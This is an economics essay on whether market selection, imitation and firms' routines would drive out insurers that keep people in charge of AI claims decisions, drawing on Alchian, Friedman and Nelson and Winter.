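# Market Selection of Firms and the Survival of Costly Human Control

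## What it means for a market to select firms

Market selection is the change in an industry's make-up that results from some firms growing and others shrinking or closing, rather than from firms changing how they operate. Economists use the idea to explain how an industry can become more efficient even if its managers learn nothing. Some writers on AI risk expect selection to drive out firms that keep people in charge of AI systems, because those firms will have higher costs than rivals that hand decisions to AI. For instance, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that strict human oversight could leave a company unable to compete. Whether these writers are right depends on how selection among firms works and how strong it is.

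Two hypothetical insurers sell the same home policy at the same price. Both use AI to read claims, check coverage, look for fraud and propose a payout. At the supervised insurer, a claims handler reviews every proposal and approves, changes or rejects it. At the automated insurer, the AI's decision is final and any payout goes out immediately. The supervised insurer pays more staff, and its customers wait longer. What would have to happen for the supervised insurer to disappear?

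Both firms have rough real-world counterparts. In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched a system in Australia for claims on food that spoils during a power cut. Seven AI agents verify the cover, the weather and the payout amount in under five minutes, and then a person makes the payment decision, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. Lemonade, a US insurer built around AI from the start, is nearer the automated end. Its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing for investors, reports that handling a pet claim cost it $14 in 2025, down from $44 in 2021.

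In this report, human control means that people in a firm have real power to decide, check or stop what its AI systems do. A claims handler who has ten seconds per claim and approves everything does not have that power. Control cost is the extra cost per unit of output, including delay, that a firm bears by keeping human control. It should be measured against the same firm without human control, so the gap between Allianz's costs and Lemonade's would be a poor measure of it.

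NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), from the association of US state insurance regulators, puts the industry's 2025 spending on handling claims at $86.0 billion, about 9% of its $958.7 billion in earned premiums. Human approval of AI decisions could only be part of that spending. Lemonade (2026) reported a claims-handling ratio of 5% for the second quarter of 2026, though it sells a different mix of policies and calculates the ratio on a different premium base.

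Control cost can also be negative. Claim payments took up about 58% of US premiums in 2025, so a human check that costs 3% of premiums pays for itself if it cuts wrongful payments enough to lower total claim payments by a little over 5%.

### Three ways human control can vanish

The supervised insurer can lose customers to its rival until it is small or gone. It can also stay in business and copy the rival, which is imitation. Or its owners can drop the claims handlers without any competitive pressure, perhaps because they trust the AI or find the handlers a nuisance. In all three cases customers end up with no person deciding their claims, but only the first is market selection. The difference matters because a rescue that kept the supervised insurer open would preserve human control if closure were the threat, but not if its managers were about to copy the rival.

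Allianz shows that a firm's survival reveals little about its human control. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* states that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in its German pet insurance business in 2025. The same group keeps people involved in its Australian food claims. Human control can therefore disappear from one line of business and remain in another without any firm closing. The group's stated principle of human oversight requires designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene or correct outcomes. This is looser than requiring a person to approve each payout, and a firm could move from the stricter version to the looser one while still calling it human oversight.

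Outsiders cannot easily tell why Allianz automated those pet claims. The company describes savings as an outcome of its AI strategy, not the starting point, and it emphasizes payouts within hours. Rivals offering fast payouts may also have pushed it to automate, and imitation is hard to distinguish from free choice in the data.

Selection, at least, can be separated from the other two. *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) uses an identity that the geneticist George Price devised for biological populations. It splits any change in an average into a part due to shifts in the members' relative sizes (selection) and a part due to change inside the members. Suppose the supervised insurer starts with half the market, falls to 40%, and also stops reviewing a quarter of its claims. Human control then covers 30% of the market, down from 50%.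 Ten points of the fall come from lost market share and ten from the change inside the firm. Someone who saw only the 20-point total could easily attribute all of it to selection against the supervised firm.

### What selection needs

Market selection removes human control only if five conditions hold. Firms must differ in whether they keep human control. Those differences must last long enough for sales to shift between firms. Human control must cost more than it saves. More profitable firms must grow faster. And no outsider, such as a government or a rich parent company, can cover the losses of firms that fall behind.

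Selection also requires that differences between firms last. If every insurer can copy the automated one within a year, market shares hardly have time to shift, and human control disappears through imitation while all the firms survive. In *Why Incumbents Won't Catch Up*, Lemonade's chief executive, Schreiber (2026), argues that copying is close to impossible because old insurers cannot rebuild their incentives, sales networks and computer systems piece by piece. He cites an executive at Berkshire Hathaway, which owns the car insurer GEICO, who counted more than 600 legacy systems there. Schreiber has a financial interest in this claim, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Lemonade Throws Down the Gauntlet* calls it "overly bold", noting that Lemonade's combined ratio, meaning claims plus expenses as a percentage of premiums, is still far above 100. The figure for the whole US industry in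 2025 was 92.9%, by NAIC's count. But if Schreiber is right about his competitors, differences between insurers may last long enough for the market to select among them.

His own company, Lemonade, does not fit the condition that growth follows profit well. Hemenway (2026), in *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*, reports that the company lost $43.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, while its premiums in force rose 34% from a year earlier. US property and casualty insurers as a group had their best underwriting result in over two decades in 2025, and their earned premiums grew 5.5%. Lemonade can grow at a loss because it has $1.2 billion in cash and investments and spends heavily on winning customers, with profit expected later. Investors' beliefs about AI, rather than current profits, support this growth. If those beliefs are wrong, the market may for some years favor a firm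 whose costs are no lower than its rivals'.

Holm and colleagues give more ordinary reasons for a loose link between profit and growth. Owners differ in how much they want to expand, so a very profitable firm may pay out its earnings rather than invest them. A fast-growing firm may have to offer higher wages to attract staff, which raises its costs as it grows. If higher profits don't lead to more investment, the firm with the lowest costs may not grow the fastest.

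### The replicator equation

The standard model of the process is the replicator equation, which Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, applied to competing firms. In the version with unit costs it reads:

ds_i/dt = λ s_i (c̄ − c_i)

Here s_i is firm i's market share, and ds_i/dt is its rate of change over time. The firm's cost per unit of output, c_i, is written as a fraction of the price, so 0.95 means 95 cents of cost per dollar of sales. The industry's average cost, weighted by market share, is c̄. Selection strength, λ, measures how strongly a cost advantage turns into growth in market share. Firms with below-average costs gain share from those with above-average costs.

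Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, derive the equation by assuming that all firms sell at one price, p, and that each invests a share λ of its profit per unit in new capacity. Each firm then grows at the rate λ(p − c_i), or contracts if it makes a loss, and the whole market grows at the rate λ(p − c̄). The growth rate of a firm's market share is the firm's growth rate minus the market's, so the price cancels out.

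With only two kinds of firm, the equation simplifies to dx/dt = −λ g x(1 − x), where x is the combined share of the firms with human control and g is their control cost as a fraction of price. The ratio of supervised to automated business shrinks at the constant rate λg. For supervised firms to go from half the market to a tenth, that ratio must fall from 1:1 to 1:9, which takes ln 9/(λg) years, or about 2.2/(λg).

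| Cost gap (g) | λ per year | Years from half the market to a tenth | Years from half to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 44 | 92 |
| 5% | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 15 |

These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured a control cost of 5% or 30%, and the studies that Cantner and colleagues review mostly find selection among real firms to be weak or hard to detect. The table shows how much the length of the decline depends on the values chosen. Even with the same sign on every term, the decline can last a working lifetime or less than ten years.

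Still, one can estimate which rows suit an insurer, because its capacity is largely the capital it holds behind its policies. US property and casualty insurers in 2025 wrote premiums equal to about 77% of their capital, so an average one that reinvested all its profit and kept that ratio would have a λ of roughly 0.8. Lemonade had to hold about $250 million of regulatory capital at the end of 2025 against $1.24 billion of premiums in force, with reinsurers carrying part of the risk. On that basis, its λ is about 5. Both figures measure only how much growth a dollar of profit could pay for, not how readily customers switch. The 30% gap looks much less plausible for insurers. Claims handling and underwriting expenses together were about 35% of US premiums in 2025, and the automated insurer would have to eliminate most of them unless its AI were also much better at pricing risk.

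A firm can lose market share and still be profitable. Suppose the supervised insurer's cost is 0.95 and the automated insurer's is 0.90, with λ = 1 and a steady price. Both make a profit, and they grow at 5% and 10% a year. After 44 years the supervised insurer is nine times its original size but has only a tenth of the market. This requires demand to keep growing remarkably fast. If the market does not grow at all, the price settles at the industry's average cost, and the supervised insurer sells at a loss from the first day. The loss starts at 2.5% of the price and reaches 4.5% by the time the insurer's share is down to a tenth. A firm can therefore survive a 5% control cost for decades in an expanding market, but in a stagnant one someone has to cover its losses. The equation never takes a share to zero, so a firm closes only when its money runs out or its owners lose patience.

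The model also leaves out new firms, which could be automated from the day they open and would speed the decline, and it treats each firm as independent of the others. Cantner and colleagues show in simulations that a high-cost supplier can gain share when it is tied to an efficient partner further down the supply chain, because the supplier's sales rise with the partner's. If a successful car maker sells a supervised insurer's policies with its cars, the insurer might do well for that reason alone.

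Fitting the equation to data is also not enough to tell why human control declined. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), a model of traders, uses the same two-type form and describes successful behavior as spreading through both imitation and flows of capital. A curve of declining human control that fits the equation perfectly could therefore come from firms losing business, firms copying one another, or both.

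People who disagree about the supervised insurer's future mostly disagree about quantities in this model or about things it omits. Some disagree about the sign of the cost gap, g. If human checks prevent errors that cost more than the checks do, g is negative and selection favors control. If g is positive, people can still disagree about the strength of selection, which accounts for the difference between 44 years and nine. Others accept that human control will decline but expect copying to end it long before closures do, in which case old firms could survive without keeping human control. Some doubt that the pressure reaches the firm at all, because market power, patient owners, public money or a law that requires a human can sustain a costly practice for as long as the protection lasts.

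## Alchian and Friedman: competition keeps the firms that act as profit maximizers would

Economists worked out the selection argument around 1950, during a dispute about how managers think. Textbook theory held that a firm expands output until one more unit adds as much to its costs as to its revenue. When researchers asked managers, many said they set prices by adding a margin to their full costs. Critics took such answers as a refutation, while defenders insisted that managers followed the theory in their own way. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the UCLA economist Armen Alchian argued that the managers' reasoning hardly mattered, because competition sorts firms by their results. Three years later, Milton Friedman of the University of Chicago used a similar idea to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. Someone who expects competition to eliminate human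 control could rely on either version, but the two lead to different forecasts.

### Survival without foresight

Alchian's first point is that nobody can follow the instruction "maximize profit" when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible profits and the ranges for different actions overlap. Suppose an insurer expects $8 million from automating its claims, but the result could be anything from a $10 million loss to a $26 million gain. Keeping human review would earn between $4 million and $8 million, with an average of $6 million. Nobody can say until afterwards which choice maximizes profit. The owners can prefer one range of outcomes to the other, but that depends on their taste for risk.

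Alchian knew the problem from his own work. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) describes his research on aircraft costs at RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The standard formulas for predicting how much labor an aircraft would need were off by an average of 25% for a run of 1,000 planes.

Alchian argued that economists can still make predictions if they know what survival requires. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has gas stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, because cars on the other roads will run out of gas. If the gasoline is moved to a different road, the traffic moves too, even though no traveler changes course. Market selection alone produces this pattern, but anyone who looked only at the survivors would probably credit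 them with good judgment.

Alchian took a second example, about how long luck can last, from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is back to even. Alchian reported that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand, with heirs taking over the game. The chance that a pair is still playing after 2n tosses is roughly 1/√(πn), which gives slightly lower figures of about 80 and 8. Chance alone would therefore produce a few very long runs. A supervised insurer's survival for a century, or an automated insurer's ten good years, is thus weak evidence about whether human review is profitable. To judge that, one would need to know how many firms started out with each practice.

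Alchian's test for survival is "realized positive profits, not maximum profits". Firms survive if they make money and disappear if they lose it, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. To make money, a firm has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing.

He applied the idea to wages. Suppose wages rise and every manager says, truthfully, that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labor per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs, so more of them survive, and the industry's average ratio of labor to capital falls. The same could happen with claims handlers. If AI gets cheaper while handlers' pay stays the same, insurers with fewer handlers per claim gain an advantage, and the industry can end up with less human control even if no insurer changes its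 policy.

Alchian thought that real managers, unable to calculate the best action, copy what successful firms have in common rather than act at random. Many business conventions, such as customary markups, began this way. Copying also protects managers, since those who depart from common practice and fail look reckless. But managers can easily copy the wrong thing. If an automated insurer thrives because it has cheap capital or prices risk well, its rivals may still attribute its success to automation. Imitation could then end human control even in an industry where the control cost is zero or negative.

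Trial and error doesn't reliably lead a firm to the best methods either. Alchian compared a firm that relies on it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without finding the top of the mound. An insurer that keeps trimming its review process may get steadily better at it and never discover that a different kind of review would catch more errors at lower cost. And when the market keeps changing, a firm can't tell whether its last change helped.

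### Friedman's as-if argument

In his 1953 essay on scientific method, Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, and that unrealistic assumptions do not count against it. In one of his examples, we can predict where a tree's leaves will be dense by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given its neighbors. The prediction works because leaves grow where there is light, even though they don't seek it. In another, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. He may not know how he does it, but he would not be an expert if he couldn't get much the same result as the formulas.

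Friedman thought firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and chose whatever gave the highest expected return. He wrote of expected returns because he accepted Alchian's point that nobody can deliberately maximize profit under uncertainty. He thought asking managers how they decide was about as useful as asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long.

Part of Friedman's evidence was natural selection among businesses. A firm whose behavior happens to match what a well-informed maximizer would do, whether from habit, chance or anything else, prospers and gains resources to expand. Other firms tend to shrink, and only outside money can keep them going. Friedman gave more weight to the theory's record of uncontradicted predictions, though he admitted that this record was hard to document. Economists also used the selection argument apart from the rest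 of his case. Sidney Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, describes the survival claim as an informal "crutch" for theories of optimization and equilibrium, and adds that many economists seem to know it only in that role.

Suppose existing home insurers spend between 93 and 97 cents per dollar of premiums, and a method nobody has tried would cost 85. By Alchian's test the 93-cent insurer does very well, however far it is from 85, whereas Friedman's as-if argument implies that the surviving insurers will be near 85. Alchian's premises lead to that result only if someone tries the 85-cent method, and he distinguished the chance that a practice appears from the chance that it survives once it has appeared. He warned that economists might be assuming too much if they took actual behavior to converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen. Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke was closer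 to Friedman. He expected that in the long run only firms that had optimized almost completely would survive, but only where firms actively compete.

### Control cost and actual rivals

By Alchian's test, human control is no handicap as long as every insurer pays for it. If they all review claims by hand at a cost of 5% of the price, customers cover that 5%, just as they cover the cost of paper or rent. Human control becomes a handicap when a rival stops paying for it. AI that could review the claims has no effect on this competition until an insurer uses it.

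The first such rival may not do much damage. In a market that isn't growing, where the price settles at the industry's average cost, a supervised insurer's loss is the control cost multiplied by the automated firms' share of the market. If the control cost is 5% of the price, the loss is 0.05% of the price when one automated insurer holds 1% of the market, and 1% of the price when automated firms hold 20%. The danger therefore depends on how quickly automated firms expand or how many new ones open.

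On Friedman's version, we should expect trouble much earlier. If survivors act as if they had maximized their returns, a costly practice should disappear soon after a cheaper one becomes possible, and it matters little who adopted the cheaper one first. That is a poor forecast for an industry in which nobody has tried the cheaper practice, or only one small firm has. Friedman's version also leaves out selection strength, the λ that made the difference between a 44-year decline and a nine-year one in the replicator equation.

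But passing Alchian's test does not protect a firm permanently. Firms in an industry can keep human control for decades without a competitive disadvantage, until an entrant succeeds without it. The older firms' long survival then doesn't show that they can compete with the entrant, because they survived against different competitors.

### Motives and lasting behavior

Edith Penrose, an economist best known for her work on the growth of firms, attacked the biological comparison in 1952. Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that her main complaint was that the comparison leaves out human motives, which a theory of the firm needs because businesspeople consciously look for profit. She also thought it gave the growth of firms an "aura of naturalness" and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she pointed to John D. Rockefeller,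 who had called the growth of large businesses a law of nature and a law of God.

Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology. An early draft had no biological comparison, and he added one because readers thought it would help. His reply answers the first complaint fairly well, since his 1950 essay leaves room for deliberate action and uses the random travelers only as a starting point. Penrose's worry about inevitability is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how people use such a theory. People who hear that competition "selects against" human control may forget that legislators, owners and customers help decide what the competition rewards. Penrose grew friendlier to evolutionary economics later in life.

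She also objected, in Gojon's (2023) summary, that an economist who could tell which firms will survive would know how to make a profit, and should therefore be rich. Alchian's essay suggests a partial answer. The economist predicts only which kinds of firm will do relatively better if conditions change in a stated way, as in the wage example, and not which firm will win. The objection still has some force against anyone who is certain that human control loses money, because that belief is in effect an investment tip and should be treated as cautiously as any other.

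Winter raised a different problem in 1964, in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*. Selection can change an industry only if firms keep behaving as they did when they succeeded. Suppose every insurer tossed a coin each January to decide whether people would review its claims that year. The automated insurers would make more money and grow, but the next January, on average, half of all insurers would again choose human review, whatever they had done the year before. Capital would keep moving toward the previous year's winners without making human review any less common, however large the cost advantage of automation. As Levallois notes, Alchian never made clear what keeps a firm's behavior constant through time, and both Penrose and Winter regarded this as a serious weakness.

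Winter's other condition is that growth follows profit. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, presents Winter's work as an attempt to find when selection could favor maximizers, so Winter was partly repairing Friedman's argument as well as criticizing it. The repair is plausible for human control because an insurer's staffing, software and rules for approving claims do not change every year. Winter and Richard Nelson later developed the idea in a model of firms that follow settled routines.

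### Does the long run match the textbook?

The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, economists should start from the selection process itself, since it implies profit maximization only "in certain circumstances". A defender of Friedman can answer that maximization is convenient shorthand and that nobody needs the full process if the shorthand predicts well. That is reasonable for questions about an industry's eventual state, provided the industry reaches it. But people who ask about the survival of human control usually want to know how long it will last and what could interrupt its decline, and the shorthand leaves out both.

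Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, did roughly what Koopmans asked for. They modeled an economy in which firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings and may follow rules that do not maximize profit. The first half of Friedman's claim holds in this model. If two owners are equally patient and use the same technology, but one owner's firm maximizes profit and the other's repeatedly does clearly worse, the worse firm's share of the industry's capital shrinks toward zero.

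Equal patience matters a great deal here. In their model, an owner's discount factor, β, measures how much next year's consumption counts relative to this year's, and long-run survival depends on β multiplied by the gross return on investment. Suppose a supervised insurer turns each dollar invested into $1.05 after a year, and an automated one turns it into $1.10. If the supervised insurer's owner has a β of 0.98 and the other owner has a β of 0.93, the products are 1.029 and 1.023. The supervised insurer eventually takes over, despite its lower return, because its owner reinvests more. These values are illustrative, and a difference of 0.05 in β is large, but the example shows that a firm with patient owners may survive a control cost that seems large enough to eliminate it.

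The second half of the claim, that the industry ends up where standard theory predicts, can be false. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, one firm makes mostly good x, the other makes mostly good y, and consumers want the two goods together. When the first firm has a good year, it reinvests and makes too much x, so the price of x collapses. The firm loses money and shrinks, and then the same thing happens to the other firm. If the goods are strong enough complements, these swings never end and the economy never settles into the efficient arrangement, even though both firms maximize profit.

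In a further example, which is worse for Friedman, Blume and Easley add two inefficient firms, each of which makes less than a suitable combination of the efficient firms could make from the same inputs. When the two goods are strong enough complements, only the inefficient firms survive. Their output is a more even mix of the two goods, which probably protects them from the swings in prices. In a related simulation, an efficient newcomer that started with a third of all the capital lost it. Competition therefore doesn't always favor the more efficient firm, even in a model with no luck in it. But the example depends on an unusual pattern of demand, so it doesn't show that high-cost insurers are likely to outlast low-cost ones.

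Blume and Easley also tested whether investors would stop the waste by moving their money, as Friedman's supporters might argue. If all investors forecast correctly, nobody funds an inefficient firm, so there is nothing for selection to eliminate. If investors disagree, selection acts on the investors, and those with mistaken beliefs can survive. In one example, an investor always puts an eighth of his savings into a technology that produces 20% less than an available alternative. A second investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly, and he drives out the first only if he starts with more than about 99.9% of the wealth. Lemonade's growth at a loss showed that investors can expand an automated firm before it makes a profit, and they could also keep a supervised firm open, for good or bad reasons.

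Some models support the as-if argument. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo 2009) models firms that enter an industry one at a time, whether or not there is profit to make. Each firm picks its output at random, keeps it forever, and leaves when its accumulated profits turn negative. After enough time, when firms are tiny relative to the market and entry is cheap, almost all the survivors are firms that happened to pick an output close to the profit-maximizing level. Survivors also need the best technology and the most favorable demand. A supervised insurer with a positive control cost, selling to the same kind of customers as its automated rivals, would not survive in this model.

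Luo's result differs from Blume and Easley's partly because her firms never change their output, so they can't overshoot after a good year. The fixed output also satisfies Winter's demand for lasting behavior. Her model relies on an endless supply of new firms where other models rely on growth. In every period there is some chance that a firm with nearly the best possible combination will enter, which Alchian would not take for granted. A real industry resembles this model more closely when new firms can open easily. An insurer, for example, needs capital and a license before it sells its first policy.

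### When hurting a rival pays

Luo's firms are also too small to influence the price much. Schaffer (1989) shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that when firms are large enough to influence it, profit maximizers are not necessarily the best survivors. A firm can give up some profit in a way that costs its competitors even more, which Schaffer calls "spiteful" behavior.

For example, suppose there are two firms, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both firms produce 30, the price is 40 and each earns 900. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If one of them raises its output to 40, the price falls to 30 and both firms make 20 on every unit. The larger firm then earns 800 and its rival earns 600. The larger firm is no longer maximizing its profit and earns 100 less than before, but it is now ahead because its rival earns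 300 less.

| Output of firm A | Output of firm B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 800 | 600 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

If a firm only has to avoid losses to survive, both firms survive, because both are profitable in every row. Firm A's lead matters if the two compete for the same investors, or if the richer one can outspend the other in a later price war. Firm B can also respond, and its most profitable reply to an output of 40 is to cut its own output to 25, which raises the price to 35 and firm A's profit to 1,000. That is more than the original 900, so firm A's aggression also makes sense as ordinary profit-seeking.

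A supervised firm could use the same tactic. Suppose firm A has a control cost of 4, so its units cost 14 each. If it produces 40 while the automated firm B stays at 30, it earns 640 against B's 600, despite its higher costs. But the automated firm can do this too, and at lower cost. If both produce 40, the supervised firm earns 240 and the automated one 400. If each firm aims for the largest possible lead over the other, the supervised firm produces 43 and the automated firm 45. The price falls to 12, and the supervised firm loses 86 while its rival earns 90. Having only one competitor therefore protects a high-cost firm if that competitor seeks only to maximize its own profit, but protects it much less if the competitor tries to drive it out of the market.

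## Nelson and Winter: routines, search and selection

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, offered an explanation of why a firm's behavior would last long enough for selection to work on it, which neither Alchian nor Friedman had done. In their theory, a firm runs on routines, its settled ways of doing things. It searches for new routines mainly when its results disappoint, and it grows or shrinks with its profits. Human approval of AI decisions is one such routine, and a firm can drop it and stay in business long afterward.

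The theory has three kinds of routine. Operating routines govern how a firm uses its existing staff and equipment, including who approves a claim. Investment routines determine how much capital the firm adds or lets wear out. Search routines change the other routines, for example through a research budget or a yearly review of costs.

A routine is what people in a firm regularly do, which may differ from the written rules. Nelson and Winter give the example of a workplace that is officially open from nine to five but where little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Similarly, an insurer's manual may require claims handlers to review every claim in full, even though their routine is to approve whatever the AI proposes. In that case, the insurer has already lost human control over claims without anyone having chosen to give it up.

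Firms also remember their routines by carrying them out. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. An experienced handler may sense that a claim is wrong before she can say why. Such skills fade without practice, and Nelson and Winter point out that drills cost money and are poorer practice than real work. An insurer that stops reviewing claims may therefore find it hard to start again five years later, when its best handlers have left and the others are out of practice.

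### Routines as truces

People in a firm want different things. The head of claims may want a large department, while the finance director wants lower costs. Nelson and Winter described a working routine as a truce between such people. Everyone works and complains about as much as usual, and nobody demands big changes. Most of the terms are unwritten, so people avoid anything that a colleague might take as an attack. As a result, a firm may pass up a change that looks easy and obvious to an outsider.

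At the supervised insurer, the finance director may know that automatic approval would save money but still not propose it, because the head of claims would oppose it. This keeps human approval in place whether or not it benefits customers.

Zbaracki and Bergen (2010), in *When Truces Collapse*, observed such a truce at a manufacturer. Its sales and marketing groups tolerated their different views of the market as long as price changes were small, but major price changes led to open conflict. If claims departments work the same way, an insurer that abolished human review in one step would provoke a fight. Raising the limit below which the AI pays without review a little each year would probably meet much less resistance.

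### One period of the model

Nelson and Winter built several simulation models. Their model of Schumpeterian competition, in which firms compete through new techniques as well as price, repeats the same steps each period.

Each firm i produces output Q_i from its capital K_i. Its productivity, A_i, is output per unit of capital:

Q_i = A_i K_i

The price depends on the industry's total output, Q, through the demand function D:

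P = D(Q)

Profit per unit of capital is revenue minus production cost, c, and spending on imitation and innovation, r_m and r_n:

π_i = P A_i − c − r_m − r_n

Search is a lottery. A firm that spends more wins more often, and a_m and a_n measure how far the money goes:

Pr(imitation draw) = a_m r_m K_i
Pr(innovation draw) = a_n r_n K_i

A firm that wins an imitation draw can copy the best productivity in the industry, Â. One that wins an innovation draw gets a random new technique with productivity Ã_i. The firm then keeps the best technique it has:

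next A_i = max(A_i, Â if it imitates, Ã_i if it innovates)

Finally, the firm invests. A share δ of its capital wears out, and it buys new capital at the rate I_i:

next K_i = (1 − δ + I_i) K_i
I_i = max{0, min[1 + δ − μ_i/ρ_i, F(π_i)]}

Here ρ_i is the price divided by the firm's unit production cost with its new technique, and μ_i is the ratio it aims for. In one version μ_i = (2 − s_i)/(2 − 2s_i), where s_i is the firm's market share, so larger firms restrain their investment more to keep the price up. F(π_i) is the most investment the firm can finance. A profitable firm can spend its profit and borrow against it, but a firm with losses can't replace all the capital that wears out.

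Suppose ten supervised and ten automated insurers each have 100 units of capital. A unit of capital supports 1.00 policies at a supervised insurer and 1.05 at an automated one. Production costs 0.95 per unit of capital, and search costs another 0.01. The price is 2,050 divided by total output, so it starts at 1. The control cost is then about 4.5% of the price. The figures below assume that no insurer wins a draw in the first year.

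| | Supervised insurer | Automated insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Output in year 1 | 100 | 105 |
| Profit per unit of capital in year 1 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Growth of capital after year 1 | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| Profit per unit of capital in year 2 | −0.007 | 0.041 |

All twenty insurers expand after the first year, which pushes the price down to about 0.95. The supervised insurers now lose money and let their capital shrink by about 2%, while the automated ones keep growing. If nothing else happened, the supervised insurers would decline much as in the replicator equation. But every year they also spend money on search, which has some chance of success, and a successful attempt at imitation gives them their rivals' technique.

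### What the simulations found

In one set of runs, Nelson and Winter simulated industries of two to 32 firms over 25 years. Half of the firms paid for both innovation and imitation, and the rest only imitated. The innovators often did worse, especially in industries with many firms, because the imitators got the same techniques without paying to discover them. Innovators were safer when the large imitators limited their expansion.

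In another set of simulations, Nelson and Winter studied what makes an industry more concentrated, meaning that a few firms come to hold most of the market. Firms that started out equal became unequal partly through luck, since a firm with a good early draw earned more, grew, and could then pay for more draws. Concentration rose more when technology advanced quickly, when imitation was hard, when the results of innovation varied widely, and when successful firms expanded aggressively instead of holding back to keep the price up.

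These results give little reason to expect that supervised firms will survive with their human control intact. If imitation is hard, the automated leaders pull away, and if it is easy, the surviving firms stop using human approval. Human approval lasts in this model only if it raises productivity or if nobody has found the cheaper technique. The first firm to automate may not be the one that profits most from it.

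### Why approval can end before the firm does

Firms search all the time in Nelson and Winter's model of Schumpeterian competition, but in their model of economic growth, firms search only when their return on capital falls below a target of 16%. The second rule explains how a profitable firm can keep a costly practice for years.

Suppose the supervised insurer earns 18% with human approval and could earn 21% without it. A profit maximizer would drop approval, but an insurer that follows the 16% rule keeps it because 18% is good enough. Its managers may never work out the 21% figure, and the truce discourages them from trying.

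Then automated rivals expand, the price falls, and the supervised insurer's return drops to 14%. It is still profitable and nowhere near closing, but it starts to search. It might find savings in its offices or advertising, or find review software that lets handlers work faster and keep human control at a lower cost. But the rivals' method is already known to work, and the claims department is a large and visible expense. If the insurer copies them, its return recovers to, say, 17%, and it stops searching. The insurer has survived, but people no longer decide its customers' claims.

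Human approval is at risk before the firm itself is, because disappointing profits start a search long before they would close the firm. If a searching insurer has a 10% chance each year of successfully copying its automated rivals, the chance that it still has human approval after ten years is 35%. After 44 years, the length of the decline that the replicator equation gave when selection was weak, the chance is about 1%. The 10% is invented, but even at 3% a year, about three-quarters of the supervised insurers would have copied their rivals within those 44 years.

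Some firms don't search when they are in trouble. Nelson and Winter describe a firm that keeps to its old ways, hopes that the bad times will pass, and looks only for money to carry on. The crisis often comes when it has to replace a large piece of equipment and can't pay for it. For an insurer, that might be its claims system. The firm then shrinks and continues as before on a smaller scale, and after several rounds of this it may disappear. This is market selection in the strict sense, which Nelson and Winter thought less typical than search.

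Nelson and Winter also argue that a firm loses its workable truce when its routines are no longer profitable, so it is unlikely to act as though one rational person were in charge. The head of claims might lose the fight over approval, or might win it and leave the insurer to cut something more useful. *Truce Breaking and Remaking* (2015) examines Citibank during its financial crisis of 1990, using the private archives of its chief executive, John Reed. The study treats breaking old truces and making new ones as a central part of how a chief executive changes a firm's routines. It covers only one bank and relies on Reed's own papers, which probably exaggerate his importance.

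Good results make a firm less likely to search for new practices, but a profitable firm can still lose human approval by accident. In one of Nelson and Winter's examples, a sales manager asks an assistant to look into falling sales, and the study could end in a redesigned product. An insurer that asks someone to look into complaints about slow payouts could end up removing the human handler, even if its profits were never threatened.

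### Objections to the theory

Critics often complain that "routine" covers too much. Lorenz, in *Organisational Routines In the Light of 'Old' Evolutionary Economics*, notes that if routines include deliberate choice and conscious problem-solving, it is hard to say what isn't a routine. Nelson and Winter are open to this charge, since they count a firm's strategy and its habits of problem-solving as routines. They anticipated the objection, arguing that a firm can search in a routine way and still get unpredictable results. That is true, but it leaves unclear what evidence would count against the theory.

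Researchers could define the routine of human approval beforehand, for instance as the share of claims on which a handler has the time and authority to overrule the AI. If insurers with high profits dropped approval as quickly as struggling ones once a cheaper method appeared, the idea that disappointing profits drive firms to search for new routines would be wrong in this case.

Lorenz also complains that Nelson and Winter gave the truce only five pages and that later researchers concentrated on knowledge and skill instead. This gap matters here because whether an insurer keeps its claims handlers surely depends in part on who has power inside the firm. The simulation models leave out such conflict.

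Another objection is that the models have too many free parameters. Even the simple version above needs values for the cost and success of both kinds of search, the spread of innovations, the limits on borrowing and the target markup, and a modeler can get many different histories by changing them. Windrum (2004) explains that economists in this tradition turned to simulation because they could not solve such complex models by ordinary mathematics. Nelson and Winter responded to the objection by varying the settings and looking for results that persisted. In *Modeling Industrial Dynamics with Innovative Entrants*, Winter and colleagues later derived the long-run behavior of a related model mathematically and used simulation alongside the proofs.

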